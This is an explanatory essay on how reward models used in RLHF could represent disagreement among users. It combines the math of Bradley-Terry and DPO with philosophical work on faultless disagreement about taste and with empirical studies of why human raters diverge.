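# How Reward Models Should Represent Disagreement About What Is Good or Pleasant

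## Reward models and the problem of users who disagree

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score meant to reflect how much people would like that reply. Developers of AI assistants use these scores to train the language model that writes the replies, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two replies to the same prompt and pick one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices.

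People often disagree about which answer is better. One reader finds a three-line answer clear and another finds it curt, yet a standard reward model gives it the same score for both. Researchers have proposed replacing the single score with a distribution of scores for each answer, a set of scoring functions that each represent one point of view, or a separate score for each user.

### From choices to a trained assistant

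Developers train a language model to continue text, tune it on examples of good replies, and then collect comparisons between replies. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the last step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct text to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one. Their sample record comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Such a record, called a pairwise comparison, contains the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one.

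*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its preference data. Workers hired through crowdsourcing sites chatted with a model about whatever they liked. At each turn they chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, then continued the conversation from there. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. At one stage roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed, on average, about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Workers could also state how strong each preference was, but the researchers used those ratings only to discard the weakest preferences. They treated every remaining comparison as a win or loss of equal weight.

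Developers still collect such choices. Anthropic engages workers for "preference selection", according to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the text used during reinforcement learning. Developers can also combine a learned preference score with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on several weighted signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

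To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $A$ and $B$ for two replies, and $r(x, A)$ for the score of $A$. The chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify only the differences between scores.

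The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

as small as possible, where $y_w$ is the reply that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. This quantity is close to zero when the winner already scores far above the loser, and it grows when the order is wrong.

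Next comes the language model that writes the replies, which the field calls the policy. It produces replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Left to itself this process tends to exploit the reward model's errors, so the training objective includes a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

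Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model that training started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

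$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The resulting loss contains the policy's own probabilities in place of scores, and developers can minimize it directly on the recorded pairs, without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) still assigns every reply one score, but that score is now implicit in the policy's probabilities.

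Both routes therefore assume that one score per reply explains everyone's choices. The Bradley-Terry model allows for noise, so a person picks the lower-scored reply about a quarter of the time when the scores differ by 1, but it assumes that everyone shares the same scores. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call this the preference homogeneity assumption. They prove that a population whose members each follow their own Bradley-Terry model does not, in general, follow any single one. The mismatch can be detected only with three or more replies, because with two, some score gap will reproduce any split. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted score as that of a "mythical" user whose tastes would best account for all the recorded choices.

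Part of the cause is that the standard training objective drops the index that identifies who made each choice, as *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting for differences between raters, notes. The chooser's identity is an obvious example of hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as any information that affects people's choices but does not reach the reward model. Another example is the criterion a worker had in mind.

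### Ten users and two replies

Suppose ten users ask an assistant the same question, and the assistant can give a short reply or a long one. Six users mildly prefer the short reply, valuing it at 1 and the long one at 0. The other four strongly prefer the long reply, valuing it at 3 and the short one at 0. The average score is 0.6 for the short reply and 1.2 for the long one.

Those averages count one user's 3 as worth three of another user's 1s, which assumes that scores can be compared between people. The users' choices cannot confirm that assumption. If each user always picks the reply they value more, which is how Siththaranjan and colleagues model choice once the hidden context is fixed, then asking each of the ten users once gives the short reply six wins and the long reply four. The ten records would be the same if the minority's 3 were 0.1 or 300, because a comparison records only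 which reply won.

Anyone who wants the strengths has to get them another way. For instance, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured welfare from people's numerical ratings of four coffees in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Ratings again raise the question of comparability because raters differ systematically in how they use a scale, a problem *PEBS* addresses.

The 60/40 split also depends on users choosing reliably. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with that user's own scores. Under that assumption, each of the six users in the example picks the short reply only 73% of the time, while each of the four picks the long one 95% of the time. The short reply then wins about 46% of comparisons, even though the users' tastes haven't changed, because people choose against a mild preference more often than a strong one.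 Strength of preference therefore affects noisy choices, and many repeated choices by one identified user would reveal the gaps between that user's scores. In a pool of single, unlabeled choices, this effect is mixed with everything else that influences the results.

The running example assumes that all ten choosers are reliable and have settled preferences. The second assumption may not hold in real data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some recorded answers come from people who had no preference until they were asked.

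### Four ways to write the reward

The standard form is $r(x, y)$, one number for each prompt and reply. On the ten comparisons, widening the gap in favor of the short reply lowers the loss on six records and raises it on four. The two effects balance where $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.6$, which is a gap of about 0.41. (With more replies in play, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count, a reply's average chance of being preferred to the others.)

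A distributional reward model returns a probability distribution over scores for each pair $(x, y)$. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed it to detect hidden context, because the distribution can widen when something unobserved affects the choices.

A reward ensemble is a set of functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that sum to one. Each function ranks all replies from one consistent point of view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for a set in which the weighted share of functions preferring one reply to another matches the share of people who prefer it. Their method needs those shares, but not who the people are or which groups they belong to.

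A user-conditioned reward model, $r(x, y, u)$, takes information $u$ about the user as an additional input. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) trains one on comparisons labelled with each rater's anonymous ID. Shirali and colleagues use a coarser version, in which $u$ is one of a few user types.

In the running example an ideal model of each kind would report the following.

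| Representation | Written as | Report on the short and long replies |
|---|---|---|
| One score | $r(x, y)$ | Short 0.2, long −0.2 (only the gap has meaning) |
| Distribution over scores | $p(s \mid x, y)$ | Short: 1 with probability 0.6, 0 with probability 0.4. Long: 0 with probability 0.6, 3 with probability 0.4 |
| Weighted set of functions | $r_1, r_2$ with $\alpha_1 = 0.6$, $\alpha_2 = 0.4$ | $r_1$ puts short above long; $r_2$ puts long above short |
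| Score for each user | $r(x, y, u)$ | For any of the six: short 1, long 0. For any of the four: short 0, long 3 |

The example assumes the 3s in the table. Comparisons from users who reliably choose the reply they prefer can teach a model that four in ten prefer the long reply and, if the data includes rater IDs, which users those are. These comparisons contain no information that would favor 3 over 1 as the minority's number, so the scale of a model trained on them alone would come from its design.

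### What to represent and what to say

What a reward model should represent is a separate question from what the assistant should then say, though discussions of disagreement often confuse the two. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat the representation of preferences as a design choice separate from the system's aim. That aim might be to present the range of reasonable views, to follow a view the user has stated, or to express each view in proportion to how common it is in a population. Halpern and colleagues likewise note that having a well-matched set of reward functions does not settle how to use it.

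Rafailov and colleagues give a clear example of the gap between the two questions. A language model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but nobody wants it to assert that misconception in half of its answers. The same gap exists in matters of taste. Barreto and colleagues imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other. Knowing the exact split does not settle how an assistant that cannot tell users apart should answer. It can always give the majority's reply, which fails 49% of users every time, or it can give each reply in proportion to its support, which fails everyone about half the time.

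Even a single score for each reply doesn't determine how often the trained policy will give it, because that also depends on $\beta$ in the training objective. Suppose the starting model writes the short and long replies equally often, and the fitted gap is 0.41. With the same reward model, the best policy gives the short reply 60% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$.

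The representation limits what the assistant can do. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user who have opposite tastes. Each type values one of two replies at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mix of replies yields an average of 1/2, while a policy that chooses replies by user type yields 1. In the running example, giving everyone the short reply yields an average of 0.6, and giving everyone the long reply yields 1.2. Matching the reply to the user yields 1.8, but the assistant needs some information about who is asking to do this.

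## Whether "good" and "pleasant" have one right answer

A reward model needs the user as an input only if the right score depends on who the user is. If some fact settled whether the short reply is more pleasant than the long one, either the six users or the four would be wrong, and developers could treat all ten choices as noisy measurements of that fact. Philosophers and linguists have long argued about whether such facts exist, mostly using food and roller coasters as examples, and their positions correspond fairly closely to the forms a reward function can take.

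We can test them with a simple exchange. Ida is one of the six who prefer the short reply, and Tom is one of the four who prefer the long one. Both read the short reply carefully. Ida says it is pleasant, and Tom answers, "No, it isn't."

### A contradiction in which nobody seems wrong

Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) gives such cases their usual name and definition. A disagreement is faultless when one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the work well, and either would be making a mistake if she changed her mind. Some disputes about taste do involve error, for instance when one person has forgotten what an actress looked like. Kaiser and Rudin (2021) contrast two disagreements about a wine. If Sam calls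 it tasty and Alex denies this, both can be right, but if they disagree about whether it comes from Oregon, one of them is wrong.

Kölbel then gives a short proof that faultless disagreement is impossible. Its two premises are that a claim is true exactly when things are as claimed, and that believing something untrue is a mistake. If the short reply is pleasant, Tom believes something untrue and has made a mistake. If it isn't, Ida has, so one of them is at fault either way. Anyone who thinks neither is at fault has to reject a premise or deny that they really contradict each other.

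Realists accept the proof and conclude that one of the two is wrong. For them, the correct form is a single score, $r(x,y)$, and Tom's choice is an error even if he would make it every time. MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, argues that this misdescribes how people use such words. People who know first-hand how a food tastes call it tasty if they like it and not tasty if they don't. Nobody says, "I love orange juice and hate tomato juice, but perhaps tomato juice is tastier." Tastes differ so much that if tastiness were a property like redness, liking a food would be a very unreliable way to detect it. People would also lose confidence when others disagreed, as they do about colors.

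The realist can reply that people overrate themselves at things they do badly. MacFarlane cites an experiment in which students who scored in the bottom quarter on a grammar test placed themselves, on average, around the 60th percentile. But children learn "tasty" by hearing it while they enjoy their food, which makes it hard to see how the word came to name a property most people can barely detect.

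### "Pleasant to me"

The simplest way to clear both speakers is to say that each left something out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008) makes the point with old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. The artist assumes that the monster would find her attractive, as though attractiveness were a function of the person alone:

$$\text{Attractiveness}: \text{Entity} \to [0, \infty).$$

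Attractiveness is a function of two arguments, the admirer and the entity. A summary in MinibearRex's 2012 repost allows a second reading, in which attractiveness belongs to the entity alone but each observer has their own process for judging it. In a reward model, the first reading is $r(x,y,u)$, and the second is a separate function $r_u(x,y)$ for each user $u$. Both contain the same information. A single $r(x,y)$ fitted to everyone's choices leaves out the user.

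Contextualists hold that the missing argument is part of what the speaker claims. Ida means "pleasant to Ida", and Tom means "pleasant to Tom". Both can then be right, but they no longer contradict each other. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, compares a case where the speaker really is part of the content. If John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary replies "No, I'm not a doctor", her "No" makes no sense, whereas Tom's "No" is natural.

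MacFarlane argues that contextualism also has trouble explaining agreement and changes of mind. Two people who both like raisins agree that raisins are tasty, even if each believes the other dislikes them, so what they agree on isn't a claim about either person's palate. Someone who loved fish sticks as a child may later say "I was wrong about that," but on the contextualist account that person has nothing to retract, because the child did like them.

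One contextualist reply is that Ida may mean "pleasant to us". Lasersohn tests this with an example in which Mary says a roller coaster isn't fun and John answers, "Oh, yes it is!" If "fun" meant fun for everyone in the group, Mary's dislike would prove her right and John's answer would be irrational. If it meant fun for most of the group, John could win the argument with a survey, which also seems wrong.

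"Pleasant to people in general" is the reading closest to what a pooled score measures, and it has a similar problem. Lasersohn imagines a man who can truthfully call cataloguing his paper clip collection fun while knowing that nobody else would enjoy it. So even if a reward model perfectly predicted what people in general like, we could not tell from its score whether Ida's remark was right.

Lasersohn rejects another reply, that Ida and Tom disagree only about how to use the word "pleasant". He argues that an onlooker can report that John thinks roller coasters are fun and Mary thinks they aren't, and that this report describes opposed beliefs about roller coasters. Supposing that the speakers think they share the same tastes doesn't help much either. MacFarlane notes that such exchanges sound just as natural between people who know their tastes differ.

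These objections are about what sentences mean, and they count less against the two-argument reward function. A pairwise comparison records which reply Tom chose, and a model can predict that choice from who Tom is without a theory of what he meant by "No".

### One claim, judged from different places

Relativists keep the contradiction and change what it takes for a claim to be true. On Lasersohn's account Ida and Tom assert and deny the same content, but that content has a truth value only once someone supplies a judge. Semanticists already treat the content of a sentence as true or false relative to a time and a possible world. Lasersohn adds a person:

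$$\text{content}: (\text{individual}, \text{time}, \text{world}) \to \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}.$$

"The short reply is pleasant" is true for Ida and false for Tom. They still contradict each other, because the sentence and its negation cannot both be true for the same judge. Kölbel reaches a similar position by amending the second premise of the proof, so that it is a mistake to believe what is not true from one's *own* perspective.

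The judge of what is fun or pleasant is usually the speaker, but Lasersohn describes cases where it is someone else. When a father is asked how his two-year-old liked the rides and says the merry-go-round was fun, he is speaking for the child. Someone who urges a friend to come bowling by saying "It'll be fun!" is predicting that the friend will enjoy it. A person who asks whether something is fun normally wants the listener's own view. So a rater asked which reply is more pleasant will probably answer for themselves unless the instructions name someone else, but the assistant needs to know which reply its user would find more pleasant.

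In a reward model this gives a score relative to an assessor, $r(x,y,a)$. This function has the same inputs as the contextualist's, and we cannot tell from choices alone which theory of meaning is correct. The two theories differ on what happens to earlier assertions when tastes change. MacFarlane proposes that people may assert only what is true by their present standards, and must retract an earlier assertion if it is untrue by the standards they hold now. Suppose Ida comes to dislike short replies. A contextualist lets her old remark stand, since it was true of her taste then. MacFarlane requires her to take it back, though this doesn't mean she was at fault for making it. Similarly, someone who says that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, and then hears that he has broken his leg, retracts a statement that was reasonable to make.

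*Retractions*, a paper on this argument, explains that the rules separate MacFarlane's relativism from its rivals only if they require speakers to retract, rather than merely allowing it.

MacFarlane also defends the practice on the grounds that it saves memory, using claims about what people know as his example. A computer built on contextualist lines has to store each past claim with the standard in force when someone made it. One built on relativist lines stores only the claims that pass its current standard and deletes the others. But a reward model serves many people at once, so it has no single current standard, and it needs to keep the record of whose taste lay behind each choice. The relativist rule fits better within one user's history, where choices that no longer match the user's taste are a poor guide to the next reply.

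A harder question for relativists is why Ida and Tom should bother to argue. The philosopher Huw Price, whom Kölbel discusses, holds that people argue because they take disagreement as a sign that someone has erred, and that they would lose a valuable way of pooling reasons if they stopped. Kölbel agrees for most subjects but exempts some. For example, adults who dislike chocolate ice cream still let a child call it delicious, and would object only if the child never wanted any. *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* goes further, arguing that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either party to revise a belief, which is the main thing disagreements are supposed to do.

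MacFarlane answers that arguments about taste can aim to change the other person's taste. Tom might point out how much the short reply omits, and Ida might come to like it less. Tom's view can also be ordinary statistical evidence of what other people will like. Lasersohn notes that when someone tells a friend "bowling is fun", the friend has some reason to expect to enjoy it, presuming the two have similar tastes. A user-conditioned reward model makes the same kind of inference when it predicts one person's choices from those of similar people.

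### Expressing a liking

Expressivists doubt that Ida asserted anything. In the classical version, which MacFarlane takes from A. J. Ayer's account of moral language, calling a food tasty expresses enjoyment the way smacking one's lips does. Ida has shown that she likes the reply without claiming that she does, and Tom has shown that he doesn't. Neither can be mistaken, but they may still quarrel, as people do when one likes a colleague and the other can't stand him.

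This view also has trouble explaining why Tom can answer "That's not true!" when someone calls the reply pleasant. Lasersohn points out that Mary cannot answer that way if John shouts "Whee!" on a roller coaster. Another problem is that people can use "good" and "pleasant" in sentences that express no liking. For example, "if the reply is pleasant, Ida will finish it" and "the reply is pleasant" together imply that Ida will finish it. Peter Geach, whose objection MacFarlane retells, argued that such inferences work only if "the reply is pleasant" has the same content in both places, and in the first it doesn't express anyone's pleasure.

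Later expressivists, including Simon Blackburn, have tried to rebuild logic for attitudes. Kölbel replies that if they succeed, the original proof would apply again, because it can be stated without the word "true", using the principle that if something is not so, it is a mistake to judge that it is.

Expressivism describes preference data rather well, whether or not it is right about sentences. Clicking on one of two replies is closer to expressing a liking than to asserting a fact. On this view, a score fitted to one person's clicks summarizes that person's attitudes, but there is no further fact for a score fitted to everyone's clicks to estimate. The developer must therefore decide how to combine six mild likings with four strong ones, even with more data.

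### Better and worse judges

David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) describes, and then argues against, the view that "all sentiment is right" because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself (Hume Texts Online). On this view, only one of a thousand different opinions about a subject is true, but a thousand different sentiments about the same object are all right (Fordham University's copy).

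Hume argues that some people judge better than others. Good critics have sound sense, delicate perception and practice, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. He treats their joint verdict as the standard. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a wine and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Bystanders laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong, which shows that both men were right.

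On this view Ida and Tom do contradict each other, and the better judge is more likely to be right. Tom may have noticed that the short reply is glib, or Ida may have more patience with plain prose. The standing objection is that the view is circular. If good critics are those who like good works, and good works are those that good critics like, we can't use either to identify the other. Hume answers this partly with the key on its thong, which tests a taster's perception without assuming that the wine is good. But the key shows only that the two men could detect leather and iron, not whether a hint of leather spoils a wine.

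A reward model in Hume's spirit keeps one score and lets raters differ in reliability:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\gamma_j\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big).$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is zero for a rater who guesses and large for one who reliably picks the higher-scored reply. The circularity returns if a developer must estimate both the scores and the reliabilities from the same choices. In the running example, if the short reply is better, the best fit treats the six users as perfectly reliable and the other four as pure guessers, which gives the ten records a probability of 1/16. If the long reply is better, the roles reverse and the probability is 1/64. The fit therefore favors the majority and classes four people with a firm, strong preference as guessers. Questions with checkable answers would test raters independently, much as the key did, but skill at spotting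 errors may say little about whether a reply is pleasant.

Lasersohn suggests a limit to expert authority. People may defer to a connoisseur about a wine's quality, but someone who has tried it and disliked it would rarely call it tasty out of deference. Hume also thought it pointless to look for a standard to decide between some preferences, such as a reader's preference for Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. So even on Hume's account, a single score cannot represent some differences in preference.

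### "Good" covers more than "pleasant"

Most of these arguments concern words like "tasty" and "fun". Lasersohn deliberately leaves "good" and "beautiful" aside, and MacFarlane leaves open whether the relativist treatment extends to all evaluative words, including moral ones. Kant thought beauty differed from mere pleasure. In a passage that Andow (2022) quotes, he calls it ridiculous to defend one's taste by saying that an object is beautiful "for me", because whoever calls a thing beautiful expects others to agree.

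A rater who calls one reply better may mean that it is more pleasant, that it is correct, like the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa in the PRISM example, or that it is skilful, like a program that runs faster. The rater may also be making a moral judgment, as when one reply helps with a fraud and the other declines. If Ida and Tom were disagreeing about whether the short reply is "good" rather than "pleasant", and Tom objected because it gives the wrong dose of a medicine, their disagreement would no longer be faultless, and Ida should check the dose.

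The simplest formula that respects the difference has two parts:

$$r(x,y,u) = c(x,y) + p(x,y,u),$$

where $c$ covers what is correct whoever asks and $p$ covers what pleases this user. (Moral disagreement fits neither part comfortably, since people dispute whether it has one right answer.) A bare comparison doesn't reveal which part decided it. If a developer gives every disagreement to $p$, the model may learn a user's factual errors as though they were tastes. If every disagreement goes to $c$, Tom's liking for long replies becomes an error.

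### What people say when researchers ask them

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) ran three experiments on how objective people take their ethical beliefs to be. In one measure, they told participants that someone else in the study had denied a statement the participants accepted, then asked what they made of the disagreement. Participants who think the other person must be mistaken are treating the question as having one right answer. According to the philosopher Beebe's summary, participants rated ethical statements as more objective than statements of taste or convention, and almost as objective as scientific ones. Ratings varied a good deal between people and between ethical issues. In later work by Goodwin and Darley, participants who thought most people agreed with an ethical claim tended to see it as more objective.

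*Exploring Metaethical Commitments* (2014) reports that participants' answers also depend on the moral claim, how researchers ask, and how alike the two disagreeing people are. In *Folk moral objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) studied harmful actions and varied, among other things, whether the person who disagreed could understand the harm. Their revised design produced high rates of objectivism. A low rate in another study may therefore reflect what participants assumed about the person who disagreed.

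The evidence on beauty points against Kant's view. Cova and Pain (2012) gave participants three disagreements about beauty and three about plain facts. On average, participants said that one side must be wrong in fewer than one of the three disagreements about beauty, but in close to three of the factual ones. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2018) used a similar design with more than 2,000 people in 19 countries. Respondents could say that one party was wrong, that both could be right, or that it made no sense to ask. The paper reports large geographical differences, but most people did not treat their own judgments of beauty as valid for everyone.

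These answers record what people say about disagreement, which may not match how they behave when they disagree. *The problem of taste to the experimental test* (2024) distinguishes six versions of the old puzzle about taste and argues that the experiments are evidence that the puzzle exists. Philosophers were puzzled that people who call taste subjective still argue about it, as Tom does when he answers "No".

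## What disagreement in preference data consists of

Unlike the ten users in the running example, two real raters may choose differently for reasons other than taste. They may have understood the request differently. One may have missed an error, or had no preference and picked a response anyway.

### Ten causes in two datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets whose creators had previously released only merged ratings. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four people compared each pair, from a pool of 189 recruited through Prolific, a site for hiring study participants. They could prefer either reply, slightly or significantly, or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters each, from a pool of roughly 1,000 US-based workers hired through the data-labelling company Scale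 AI. These raters scored each reply's overall helpfulness separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

The researchers called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The conflict was sharper in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, where each reply had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

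Raters can diverge on a pair even when most people prefer the same reply. If 90% of a large population prefers one reply, four raters drawn at random will still include both opinions 34% of the time. With a 60/40 split, they will do so 84% of the time. The share of diverging pairs also depends on how many people judge each pair and how easily they can register a tie, so the gap between 39% and 24% doesn't show that MultiPref's raters have more varied tastes.

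To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes was just under 0.6 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), so the frequencies below are approximate.

| Cause | What the raters were choosing between | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
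|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Two valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | More or less detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Styles of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Levels of assumed expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Different handling of a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Different views of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
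| Comply or refuse | An answer and a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Two ways of declining | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Replies with false or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common in both datasets. In one example, which closely resembles the dispute between Ida and Tom, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one wrote 356 words while the other wrote 53. The request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is an example of underspecification. One model described itself as a robust database server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. HelpSteer2 probably has zeros for safety and for pairs of refusals because of its prompts, whereas MultiPref includes some prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to study harmful requests.

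Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect "individual predilections" rather than raters' mistakes. They also found that standard reward models favor one reply about as firmly when raters diverge as when they agree. Their conclusion about the causes of disagreement is plausible, but it depends on their own reading of the replies. If one reply is seven times as long as the other, length probably explains the disagreement, but a rater may also have clicked carelessly or may choose differently tomorrow. The "errors" row doesn't count raters' mistakes either, because it covers flaws in the replies, which one rater may miss and another may notice but forgive.

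*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups the sources more broadly into the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Kölbel's cases of faultless disagreement cast doubt on that assumption.

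### How the instructions change the answers

How much raters disagree also depends on their instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, under which raters give their own views, from prescriptive ones, under which they apply a standard someone else has written. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive instructions, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

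One experiment tested how instructions affect agreement about hate speech, using 200 Twitter posts and 60 people split at random into three groups of 20. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Pairs of people in this group gave the same answer 74% of the time, compared with about 67% expected by chance. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 94% of the time. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and agreed 73% of the time. The first and third groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them, which suggests that people given only a brief definition fall back on their own opinions.

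The experiment is small and concerns yes-or-no labels, but the same thing could happen with chat replies. Suppose we give the ten users a rule that the shorter of two correct replies is better. All ten can pick the short reply, including Tom, who still dislikes it. The records would be unanimous, but they would show only that people can follow the rule. A reward model trained on them would help enforce brevity but could not predict what Tom enjoys.

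The two kinds of instruction also call for different responses to disagreement. Under a written standard, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the developer can fix either problem. Röttger and colleagues note that when raters give their own views, disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and a high agreement rate no longer indicates good data.

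Much preference data leaves raters to interpret the question themselves. The raters for Anthropic's early data, for instance, largely decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Even if each rater applies their own reading consistently, predicting a separate score for each would preserve the confusion about the question. It would be better to ask a clearer question.

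### Three populations behind one split

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what a developer can learn from raters' answers when they divide evenly despite clear instructions. They do not assume Bradley-Terry or any other model of scores.

Take one prompt and two replies, $A$ and $B$. Every rater has a stable type $z$, which covers anything lasting about them, including their values and how they understand the task. Faced with this pair, a rater prefers $A$, prefers $B$, or has no strict preference, perhaps because the replies seem equal or impossible to compare. For raters of type $z$, let $a(z)$ be the probability of having no strict preference, and let $m(z)$ be the probability of preferring $A$ minus the probability of preferring $B$. Someone who always prefers $A$ has $m = 1$, and someone equally likely to go either way has $m = 0$. Three quantities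 then describe the population:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(Z)), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(Z)].$$

The average direction of preference is $\mu$. Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance in tendencies between people, so it is zero if everyone has the same tendency, even if their individual answers are erratic. The share of responses with no strict preference is $\alpha$.

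Most interfaces make raters pick a reply. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person without a preference then flips a fair coin. The chance that $A$ wins is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1+\mu}{2},$$

which contains neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$.

An even split means only that $\mu = 0$. Three different populations could produce it, and anonymous choices can't distinguish them, no matter how many are collected. The people may all be alike, with a preference on this pair that wavers, so that each picks $A$ half the time ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 0$). They may form two camps of equal size that never change their minds ($\tau = 1$, $\alpha = 0$). Or they may not care which reply they get, and chose only because the interface made them ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 1$).

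Their theorem gives the exact range of possibilities for any split:

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

Both limits hold because the more often a person has no preference, the less they can lean toward either answer. If $a(z) = 0.3$, the two strict answers share the remaining 0.7, so $|m(z)|$ cannot exceed 0.7. Averaging this bound over everyone gives the first limit. For the second, $m(z)^2$ is never larger than $|m(z)|$, so its average, which equals $\mu^2 + \tau$, cannot exceed $1 - \alpha$. The paper constructs a population for every combination inside these limits, so narrowing the range further requires other information.

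In the running example, $\mu = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.96, and up to 80% of responses could be random. For example, eight of the ten users may be indifferent and choose at random, while the other two prefer the short reply. If the eight split evenly, the short reply gets four of their votes plus the other two, which again makes six against four.

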